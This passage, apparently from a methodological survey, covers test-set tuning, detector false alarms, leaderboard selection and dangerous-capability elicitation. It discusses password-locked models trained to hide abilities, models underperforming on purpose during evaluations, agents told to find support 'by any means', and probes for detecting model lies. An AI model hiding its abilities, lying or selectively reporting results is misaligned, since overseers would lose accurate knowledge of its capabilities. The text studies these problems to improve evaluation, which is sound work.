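The second cut-off exists because, on average, the extra context raised the model's confidence by 0.11 while accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Jang and colleagues used labelled validation data to tune both cut-offs separately for each benchmark, choosing from 231 possible pairs in steps of 0.1. They then tried one fixed pair, 0.7 and 0.1, on every benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 69.2% with tuned cut-offs and 69.1% with the fixed pair, compared with 67.1% for direct answers. On EgoSchema, which tests understanding of long videos, the figures were 71.5%, 71.2% and 68.0%.

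The paper doesn't explain how the fixed pair was chosen. If it was picked after seeing how each pair scored on these benchmarks, a new user might not have chosen the same one. It is also unclear whether the tuning used separate items. The main text refers to test sets, but according to an appendix, the scores for most benchmarks come from the validation set. Even so, accuracy appears to change little over a range of cut-offs, so tuning them can't have added much.

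Jang and colleagues ran a formal search for the cut-offs, but the number of smaller questions used as context for each new attempt had a larger effect. With one question, the method gained 1.0 point on EgoSchema, and with two it gained 3.5. They chose two because it did best in this comparison. The same scores appear as their main results, so this setting was apparently tuned on the test set.

A fixed cut-off is more likely to work when a given score means roughly the same thing everywhere. Probabilities from one model come closer to this than the raw scores of detectors such as TruthV.

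This problem does not show up in AUROC. Suppose a detector's scores for human-written texts follow a normal distribution, and its developer sets the cut-off so that it flags 1% of them as AI-written. If all scores are one standard deviation higher on a new type of text, the detector will flag 9% of the human texts, and if they are two standard deviations higher, it will flag 37%. The AUROC stays the same in both cases.

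Detectors of AI-written text can also fail in a way that changing the cut-off would not fix. Several zero-shot detectors rely on language models tending to assign higher probabilities to text that a model wrote. In *SENTRA*, Plyler, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested three of these detectors on collections of human and AI texts. They computed AUROC separately for each type of text, such as news or reviews, and, in one experiment, for each model that generated the texts. The table gives the average AUROC, followed by the worst.

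| Detector | RAID, by text type | M4GT, by text type | MAGE, by text type | MAGE, by generating model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.25 |
| Binoculars | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.15 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.03 |

Plyler and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, but AUROC puts a limit on them. Suppose a cut-off flags a share t of the AI texts and a share f of the human texts. A randomly drawn AI text lies above the cut-off with probability t, and a human text lies below it with probability 1 − f. Whenever both happen, the AI text has the higher score, so

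AUROC ≥ t × (1 − f).

Fast-DetectGPT's worst AUROC was 0.028 before rounding. At that AUROC, it would have to flag at least 94% of the human texts to catch half of the AI texts. With a cut-off that flags 1% of the human texts, it would catch less than 3% of the AI texts. Binoculars, with an AUROC of 0.147, would have to flag at least 70% of the human texts to catch half of the AI texts.

An AUROC near zero means the detector separates the two groups well but in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of its scores would give 0.97 for this generating model but ruin the detector's results on M4GT. A user would need to know which model wrote the texts, or have labelled examples from it, to choose the sign.

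These are the worst results among seven groups of generating models, and they come from a paper that introduces a competing detector. MAGE also has shorter texts than the other two collections, which makes detection harder. But the averages on MAGE are low too. A developer who had tested Binoculars only on M4GT would have seen 0.89 and had little reason to expect 0.62 elsewhere. The competing detector averaged 0.94 across text types on MAGE, after training on labelled examples of other types of text.

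## How common tuning on the test set is, and how much harm it does

Papers rarely describe how their authors chose the settings, so most known cases of tuning on the test set were found in published code. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues discovered Tip-Adapter's search on the ImageNet test data this way. Fregonara and colleagues list more cases, some in code that thousands of other projects have copied.

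Many of these cases involve ImageNet. Its organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers report accuracy on the validation set. This leaves them no separate data for choosing settings unless they hold back some of the training pictures. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a standard programming library, checks accuracy on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the version of the model that scores highest. The code for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation set "test" in its printed output.

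GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, also has secret test labels. The developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, kept the version that scored highest on GLUE's development set and reported results on that same set. Fregonara and colleagues also list BERT, whose developers chose settings using the development set and, for small tasks, trained several times and kept the best run. BERT is a weaker example because its main GLUE results came from the official server, which scores submissions against the secret labels. For those results, the development set was ordinary validation data.

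All of these projects trained their models, so none is a zero-shot or training-free method. They show that respected teams tune on the same data they report results on, sometimes openly, but a list of examples can't show how common this is.

### No audit gives a rate

No audit seems to have measured what share of zero-shot or training-free papers use settings chosen on test data, though some have measured related things.

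In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) read 286 papers that used language models to automate programming work, all from three leading conferences. In 46.5% of the papers, the authors mentioned refining their prompts, and in 23% they named prompting as a threat to the validity of their results. In the other 53.5%, the authors may have used the first prompt they wrote, or refined it without reporting that they did. The audit didn't record which data the authors used to compare prompts, so the 46.5% figure is weak evidence of how common tuning on the test set is.

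The audit's own method shows how hard it is to judge test-set tuning from a paper. Korn and colleagues used language models to find relevant papers, tried various prompts and kept the one with the highest recall (the share of relevant papers found). They report a final recall of 98.28%, or 57 of 58 papers. They don't say whether they chose the prompt on those same 58, so readers can't tell whether the figure is test-tuned. A slightly lower recall would hardly change their findings.

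*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, has a similar gap. It used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for seven kinds of documentation, including how the data were split, but not which part was used to choose settings. It also found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, so someone could take a random sample of training-free papers and check their code for settings searches run on test data. This would give a minimum estimate of how common the practice is, since authors may have searched by hand or deleted the search code before publishing.

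Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* lists eight practices and checks ten highly cited computer-vision papers for six of them. None of the ten reported a measure of uncertainty or a significance test. Trosten left out the cherry-picking of runs, datasets, metrics and baselines because readers can rarely detect it from papers alone. The survey is tiny and had a single reader, but cherry-picking would be hard to detect in a larger one too.

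### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

Discarded attempts are easier to count when developers make them on someone else's platform. On Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote on which is better, and the votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million such comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies could test many unreleased versions at once and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 versions and Meta tested 27, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

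Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model to see how much scores vary by chance. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is unsurprising. Each copy gets its own prompts and opponents, so the copies' errors are close to independent. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies should score about 20 points above its true score.

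Real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. If the second version was better, picking it was sensible development, and the unfairness is that other companies had only one attempt. Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of many attempts, but their paper gives conflicting results. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, while a summary reports about 100 points from 10 versions.

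The researchers could not see the final scores of the companies' private versions, so the study doesn't show how much any published score gained. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

### Tuning 36,000 models on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues measured the harm directly by deliberately tuning on the test set. They used five benchmarks, with eight model designs for each. In every run, they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets, then trained a model with each of 30 random configurations, which varied settings such as the learning rate and the random starting point. They then selected one model by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy. They did 30 runs for each design on each benchmark, training 36,000 models in total.

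The table shows how many percentage points higher the test-tuned model scored on the test set than the validation-tuned one. The last column gives the inflation predicted by the formula for the luckiest of K configurations, assuming 30 equally good configurations whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

| Benchmark | Test items | Average gap | Range over eight designs | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
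| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.9 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 |

Test-tuning had a statistically significant advantage in all 40 combinations of benchmark and design. The formula is close on RTE and MRPC but too high on the other benchmarks, probably because some configurations there were clearly better than others. Test-tuning gained nothing in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, compared with only 13% on MRPC. On CIFAR-10, this was nearly always because both rules had selected the same model.

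The gap between test-tuned and validation-tuned models on CIFAR-10 was due to luck. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the selected models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new pictures, the validation-tuned ones averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%. Choosing models on the new pictures gave 86.55%, 0.39 points more than validation-tuning. That difference is about three times the gap on the original test set, which is consistent with the new set being smaller and the models' accuracy on it being lower.

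Fregonara and colleagues consider the inflation mild because, for 35 of the 40 combinations, it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs (one standard deviation of the validation-tuned score). This is less reassuring than it sounds, because on small test sets much of that variation is sampling error, and the inflation grows in proportion to the same error. Under the assumptions in the table's last column, the inflation is always about 0.9 standard errors, so with 50 test items and an accuracy of 70%, it would be about 6 points and still be below one standard error.

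### Rankings survive if every model gets the same treatment

The effect on rankings was much smaller. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the winner on each benchmark stayed the same. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, one on MRPC and one on CoLA, and the models in each pair were at most 0.3 points apart.

Those rankings average over 30 runs, whereas a typical paper uses a single split of the data. When single runs were compared, repeating the experiment changed the ranking more than tuning on the test set did. The eight models form 28 pairs. Within a run, tuning every model on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark, while validation-tuned rankings from two different runs disagreed on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

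This stability depended on tuning every model the same way. When only one model at a time was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. In a 2026 audit that Fregonara and colleagues cite, Koleiev and colleagues deliberately tuned one model on the test sets of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body, and it rose into the top ranks.

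Earlier studies of image classifiers had also found stable rankings. Researchers had reused the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years, which in theory can cause severe overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

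Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one. If years of reuse had caused the drop, one would expect gains to shrink on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. According to Fregonara and colleagues, a larger study by Roelofs and colleagues (2019) also found that overfitting on popular benchmarks was small and left rankings unchanged.

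### Zero-shot claims get less protection

These findings apply to some training-free methods. If researchers tune just one setting for each method they compare, on a test set of many thousands of pictures, the scores should be only slightly inflated and the ranking fairly reliable. The blending ratios that Li and colleagues studied are close to this case, but many zero-shot claims differ from it in several ways.

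Papers often compare a tuned method with an untuned baseline, or with a score copied from an earlier paper. This is even less fair than the comparison in which 18 of 40 models overtook a rival, because those rivals had been tuned on validation data. An untuned baseline also lacks the gain from labels, which the re-run of GDA showed can be far larger than any gap in the table.

A comparison between two methods tuned on the test set can still be unfair if one was tuned more than the other. Fregonara and colleagues gave every model on a benchmark 30 configurations from the same ranges. Suppose instead that an author tries 10 configurations of the baseline and 1,000 of the new method on the same 200 items. If every configuration has a true accuracy of 70% and errors have a correlation of 0.8 between configurations, the baseline's best score will be about 2.2 points too high and the new method's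 about 4.7. The new method will then appear to lead by 2.5 points, even though both methods are equally accurate.

Evaluation sets for zero-shot methods can also be small; Yen's test of probes on biographies used 170 claims. The average gap of 1.8 points on RTE's 509 items would grow to about 4 points with 100 items. It could be even larger when many items come from the same few people, as in the Alzheimer's recordings.

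People also usually refine prompts by hand, which may do more harm than the random search Fregonara and colleagues used. They drew their configurations without looking at earlier scores, and they warn that manual tuning or smarter search methods could produce larger gaps.

Stable rankings are also of little use when a claim is about the score itself. Tuning on the test set raised all the scores on a benchmark by similar amounts, so the rankings stayed the same, but every score was too high. Someone deciding whether to rely on a detector may be misled by a report that it catches 90% of false statements if the true figure is 84%, even if it still beats its rivals.

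Absolute scores can be too high even if nobody tunes anything, because a leaderboard's top score is the best of many. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models each time. On 14 benchmarks, the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven of them.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks. Two of the 173 systems tied for first place with a score of 79.2%, which the researchers estimate was 0.9 points too high. During 2025, the record rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To test their method of correcting scores, the researchers ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top system's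 score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Fregonara and colleagues also used labels for both of their selection rules, so their experiment gives no evidence about the results a user without labels would get.

### Automated researchers

AI agents can now run many analyses for little money, which makes selective reporting easier. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agents decided everything else, including which variables to adjust for and how to handle missing data.

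Despite the title, the study used three datasets. One concerned whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, another came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the third came from US election surveys. Four language models produced 4,946 analyses, each limited to an hour. Human researchers had already disagreed about the referees, with 20 of 29 teams finding significant evidence of bias. The models' analyses also disagreed, and in the election data some estimated a positive effect and others a negative one.

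Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was probably true. They told two further groups to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and in the more extreme version the agents had to find support by any means. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme instructions than with the sceptical ones. Describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely made only a modest difference.

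A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and rejected a third of them. It rejected 57% of the analyses run with the most extreme instructions and 21% of those run with the sceptical instructions. This narrowed the difference in conclusions but did not remove it. A user could also get around such an auditor by trying again, which would take an average of 2.3 attempts at a 57% rejection rate.

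The auditor could see every step, but readers usually see only the final report. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the decisions from each agent's code and compares them with the agent's write-up. In analyses from the study by Bertran and colleagues, the tool found "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the text.

The study tested hypotheses about people rather than benchmark scores, and the largest shifts came from agents explicitly ordered to find support. It shows what results a user could get, but not how often researchers ask for them. Still, "get the highest AUROC you can" is an ordinary request to a coding agent. If the agent can read the test labels, the request amounts to an instruction to tune on the test set, and the user may never learn how many configurations the agent tried.

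Automated analyses can also expose hidden choices. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the referee study and had them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices had mattered little. Researchers could do the same with a zero-shot paper by having agents rebuild the method from its description, without access to the test labels, and comparing the agents' scores with the published one.

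## Capability elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers and governments test new AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results influence whether a company releases a model, and with what safeguards. An evaluator who puts too little effort into finding good prompts and tools can miss a dangerous ability, so scores on these tests can be too low.

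Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer has to deal with the risk before going further. If it fails, people infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability, which is reasonable only if the evaluators tried hard enough to make it succeed.

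The opposite error occurs when evaluators try many configurations on the same tasks and report the best score. Luck inflates that score, as in any search on test data, so the developer may restrict a model that is less capable than it seemed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that evaluators can underestimate a model because users may improve it in unforeseen ways, and can overestimate it when they use the same tasks for both elicitation and evaluation.

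A dangerous capability that an evaluation misses could contribute to an attack, while a false alarm delays a product or keeps it from people with good uses for it, including network defenders. Many evaluators therefore worry more about scores that are too low.

### Twenty tasks and forty configurations

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 20 hacking tasks. The model's true success rate is 30% under all 40 configurations that the evaluator tries, and their results are independent. A single configuration will solve 10 or more tasks 4.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 40 will do so is

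1 − (1 − 0.048)^40 ≈ 86%.

The evaluator would therefore usually report that the model had crossed the threshold, although no configuration has a true rate near 50%. The table compares this procedure with others. The third and fourth rows use the normal approximation.

| Procedure | Average reported score | Chance of reaching 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One configuration, fixed beforehand, 20 tasks | 30% | 5% |
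| Best of 40, scored on the 20 tasks used in the search | 53% | 86% |
| The same, but with errors correlated at 0.8 | 40% | about 20% |
| Best of 40, scored on the 100 tasks used in the search | 40% | under 0.1% |
| Best of 40, scored on 20 new tasks | 30% | 5% |

Real configurations share many of their errors, so 86% is close to a worst case. But even the false-alarm rate in the third row is four times that of a configuration fixed beforehand.

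A search over so few tasks can also miss an ability. Suppose one of the 40 configurations has a true success rate of 60% and the other 39 have a rate of 30%. An evaluator who picks the top scorer on 20 development tasks, breaking ties at random, will find the good configuration only about 70% of the time. Otherwise, the evaluator will test a weaker configuration that scored well by luck, and will probably report a success rate near 30% on the new tasks. With 100 development tasks, the evaluator would almost always find the good configuration.

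### The case for the maximum

Some evaluators would report the highest score anyway, because the risk depends on what a determined user could get out of the model. Such a user will try more than the default prompt and may have months to experiment, as may thousands of others. Evaluators usually have days or weeks, so even their best result may fall short of what users eventually achieve. These evaluators therefore welcome some inflation in the score as a safety margin.

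The size of this margin depends on the number of tasks and configurations and has little to do with the danger. A weak model can be flagged as dangerous if one evaluator tests it with 40 prompts on 20 tasks, while a stronger model can pass if another evaluator tests it once with a bad prompt. A developer who wants a low score can also try fewer configurations.

Evaluators can address the concern about determined users by searching for configurations as hard as such a user could, then scoring the best one on tasks that the search did not use. They can also report how many configurations they tried, on how many tasks, and with how much computing and staff time. If the new score still seems too risky to rely on, they can add caution openly by lowering the threshold or by acting on the upper end of the margin of error. A score of 30% on 20 tasks is weak reassurance in any case, because a model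 with a true success rate of 50% would solve six or fewer of them about 6% of the time.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out this level. Basing the decision on whether a level can be ruled out allows for incomplete elicitation without inflating the model's score.

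The argument for reporting the maximum score is stronger when an attacker can try again. Someone breaking into a network can usually tell whether an attempt worked, and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt at a task has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time. The average score of a single attempt would then understate the danger, and even the best configuration's score might. But this is a reason to measure success within a stated number of attempts, on tasks that the search did not use, rather than to report the maximum. An evaluator can allow 40 attempts per task if a real attacker could make 40.

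### What evaluators prescribe

*Early lessons* lists five ways in which the UK institute tries to raise a model's performance. Its staff rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the output, train the model further on the relevant kind of task, get around the model's safeguards, and build scaffolding. Scaffolding is software around the model that might give it internet access, manage its files or query it repeatedly. The institute did not think these methods came close to the most that "a well-motivated actor could achieve".

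To avoid the opposite error, the institute uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, prescribes the same split in an example protocol. The evaluator elicits the model's capabilities on development tasks, then runs the model on the test tasks an appropriate number of times, with a set token budget for each task. The budget limits how much text the model can process, and therefore how long it can work on a task.

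The two organisations also try to learn what a longer search would find. METR has studied the effect of elicitation to estimate, very roughly, how a model would perform after more of it. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If that is right, an evaluator who skips elicitation may in effect be testing a much weaker model.

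The protocol is a checklist for the institute's own researchers. They should establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent data leakage, where information about the test items gets into the search. They should also fix glaring faults and try every prompting technique that might help. They should report failures as well as successes, which gives colleagues a record of what the search covered.

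Fixing bugs is harder to reconcile with a strict split. If a bug cuts off the instructions for a test task, the resulting failure doesn't measure the model's ability and shouldn't be counted. But evaluators look hardest for bugs in runs that failed. If they fix those and never check whether other runs succeeded because of a bug, the score can only go up. They can limit this bias by deciding beforehand what counts as a bug and applying the same rule to successful runs.

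How hard evaluators should search for a prompt also depends on the person in the threat scenario. *Early lessons* recommends matching the prompts to that person, so a test of what a beginner could do should use prompts like a beginner's, perhaps taken from real conversations. An expert's elaborate prompt would overstate the risk from beginners, even if the evaluator scored it on new tasks.

In practice, the time available often determines how thoroughly evaluators test a model. The institute described three tiers of testing. The first consists of automated tests, which take a few days and give little confidence that they have found the best the model can do. If they raise concerns, one or two weeks of manual elicitation follow, and the most thorough assessments take several weeks. This saves effort, but a poor prompt in the first tier can produce a low score, and then no one looks further.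 The institute treats this as an open problem.

### Declaring that the search was adequate

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts checking the justifications. One of these assumptions is that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities adequately. The developer of a high-risk system would have to stop development if it could not show that its assumptions very probably held.

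How much elicitation is adequate depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumption that elicitation was adequate by giving evaluators more access than attackers will have. An evaluator might get a version without safety training and permission to train it further, while the public can use only a monitored service. If those evaluators still can't elicit a dangerous capability, most attackers probably can't either.

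If the worry is that a model could cause harm while acting on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to outdo and must get close to the true limit of its abilities. They may not know the best method, or the model may underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming that evaluators have come close enough. Their proposal could therefore halt the development of high-risk systems even when those systems score low on every test. They accept this consequence, though critics may call it unworkable because nobody can prove that no better prompt exists. They would still run evaluations to gather information, but would not let developers use the results as proof of safety without such justification.

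Their assumptions all concern whether a low score justifies confidence that a model is safe. A developer who restricts a model because of a high score would also need to assume that selection hasn't inflated the score. This is easier to justify, because the developer only has to show which tasks the search used and which it didn't.

Either justification requires a detailed report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. An outsider would need the prompts, tools, number of attempts and search budget to judge whether a reassuring score came from a serious search.

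### Two settings worth 25 points

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the software around a model can matter, although it doesn't test dangerous abilities. An AI agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score reflects how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs all models in a simple standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

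OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the benchmark. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history, instead of deleting messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

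In September, ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both its standard harness and an adapter that includes these two features. ARC Prize reports the results for different amounts of reasoning in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
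| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |

The widely reported 99.9% is the best of the adapter's scores, but choosing the best added only about a point, while the harness made a difference of at least 36 points. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the adapter run scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. More spending does not explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. A search budget in dollars is therefore only a partial measure of how well someone elicited a model.

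The gap has narrowed slightly with the newest model but is still large. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with the adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

OpenAI found the two settings after reading the model's failed attempts, so the low score influenced the choice. But selection optimism can't account for much of the gain, because the company already used both settings in its own products, and the gap reappeared with a later model on ARC Prize's semi-private games, rather than the public ones OpenAI had used. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as developers report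 the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize chose a plain harness to make comparisons between models fair. That may be sensible, but a plain harness is a poor way to find out what a model can do at its best. Anyone who judged the danger of GPT-5.6 Sol from a harness like this would have badly underestimated it. Mixing scores from different harnesses can also lead to the opposite error, making one model look further ahead of another than it is. Constantin points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness.

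### The conditions of a network break-in

Zero Energy, the hardest hacking test from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

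Tuning on the test can't explain these successes, because the models solved the network the first time the institute used it. If the 12 runs were independent, the true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below 78%. The runs are weaker evidence about other networks, because repeated runs on one target amount to a single test item.

Some of the disclosed conditions helped the models and others hindered them. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring what they can do, but means the result does not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further conditions. The task was easier because no security team was watching and because a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended. It was harder because the models had no internet access,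 which a real attacker would have.

The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better setup might achieve more. That is fair for the models' ability on this network under these conditions, but the result isn't necessarily a floor for a real attack, in which defenders could respond and the attacker might have to start outside the network. The institute plans to test starts inside and outside the network separately in the next version, which should show how much the setup error mattered.

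GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the other models' successes. The institute acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its score of zero applies only to the conditions the institute tested.

The headline figure of five hours comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Estimating the cost of a typical break-in requires the median, though an attacker who can run many copies at once might care about the fastest run.

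### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Evaluators normally don't know a model's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it they have elicited. Researchers get around this by training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measures the hidden ability, and other researchers can try to reach that score without the password.

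In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested fine-tuning (further training of the weights) this way in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations (tasks with good solutions) was often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one hidden skill could also unlock others, even some locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, often worked too. It requires a way to score answers but no demonstrations.

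*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also tested methods that leave the weights unchanged. The researchers hid abilities with the usual password training and with a new method that is harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from models trained with the new method. An evaluator who relied on training-free elicitation would have concluded that those models could not write the code.

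The most dependable method in these experiments was therefore the one that uses labelled examples, or at least a reliable way to score answers. Evaluators should keep those examples separate from the test tasks and show that the examples revealed an ability rather than taught it. A handful of examples is unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch. When there are more, evaluators could give the same training to a model known to lack the skill and see whether it improves as much.

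Researchers installed these locks artificially, and a model that learned to underperform in some other way might be easier or harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

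## Lie detectors and other safety probes

Developers want to know when a model is lying, and some hope to detect this with a probe on its activations. An inflated score for such a probe makes a safeguard look better than it is, so people may trust a model that they should be watching more closely. On a capability test, by contrast, an inflated score exaggerates a danger.

Researchers usually count a statement as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false. They rarely have labelled examples of the lies they most want to catch, so they train a probe on lies that are easy to produce and apply it zero-shot to other kinds.

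### Building a lie detector

Several later studies reuse a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They gave the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at each token of a fact, except at the end of the sentence. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) explain in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that a fact that breaks off early could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe learned to use these activations to tell which instruction the model had received. It scores every token of a new reply and flags the reply if the average score passes a cut-off.

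Each step involves a choice. The researchers could have used other training statements, read only the last token, or kept the highest token score instead of the average. They also had to set the sign of the score by deciding which end of the scale means "lie".

They chose layer 22 based on how well the probe did on role-play scenarios. They set the cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies, and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play test. The choice of layer may have raised that figure a little, since it was also based on role-play.

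The cut-off mattered much more. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and could match the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code pooled the token scores from all the ordinary replies and set the cut-off at the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. The method as described would average the scores within each reply first, then set the cut-off at the value that 1% of replies exceed. With that correction, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. Since only a higher cut-off would catch fewer lies, the original must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies, which the AUROC would not have revealed.

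### Eight probes and fifteen personas

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) takes eight probes from earlier work and tests them on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas who reject the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther or a phrenologist. The three models gave 8,916 responses in total, half of them true.

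They count the personas' answers as lies because the model gives the opposite answer in its default role. One could object that an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying. They reply that users see the same false content either way, so a safety monitor should flag it.

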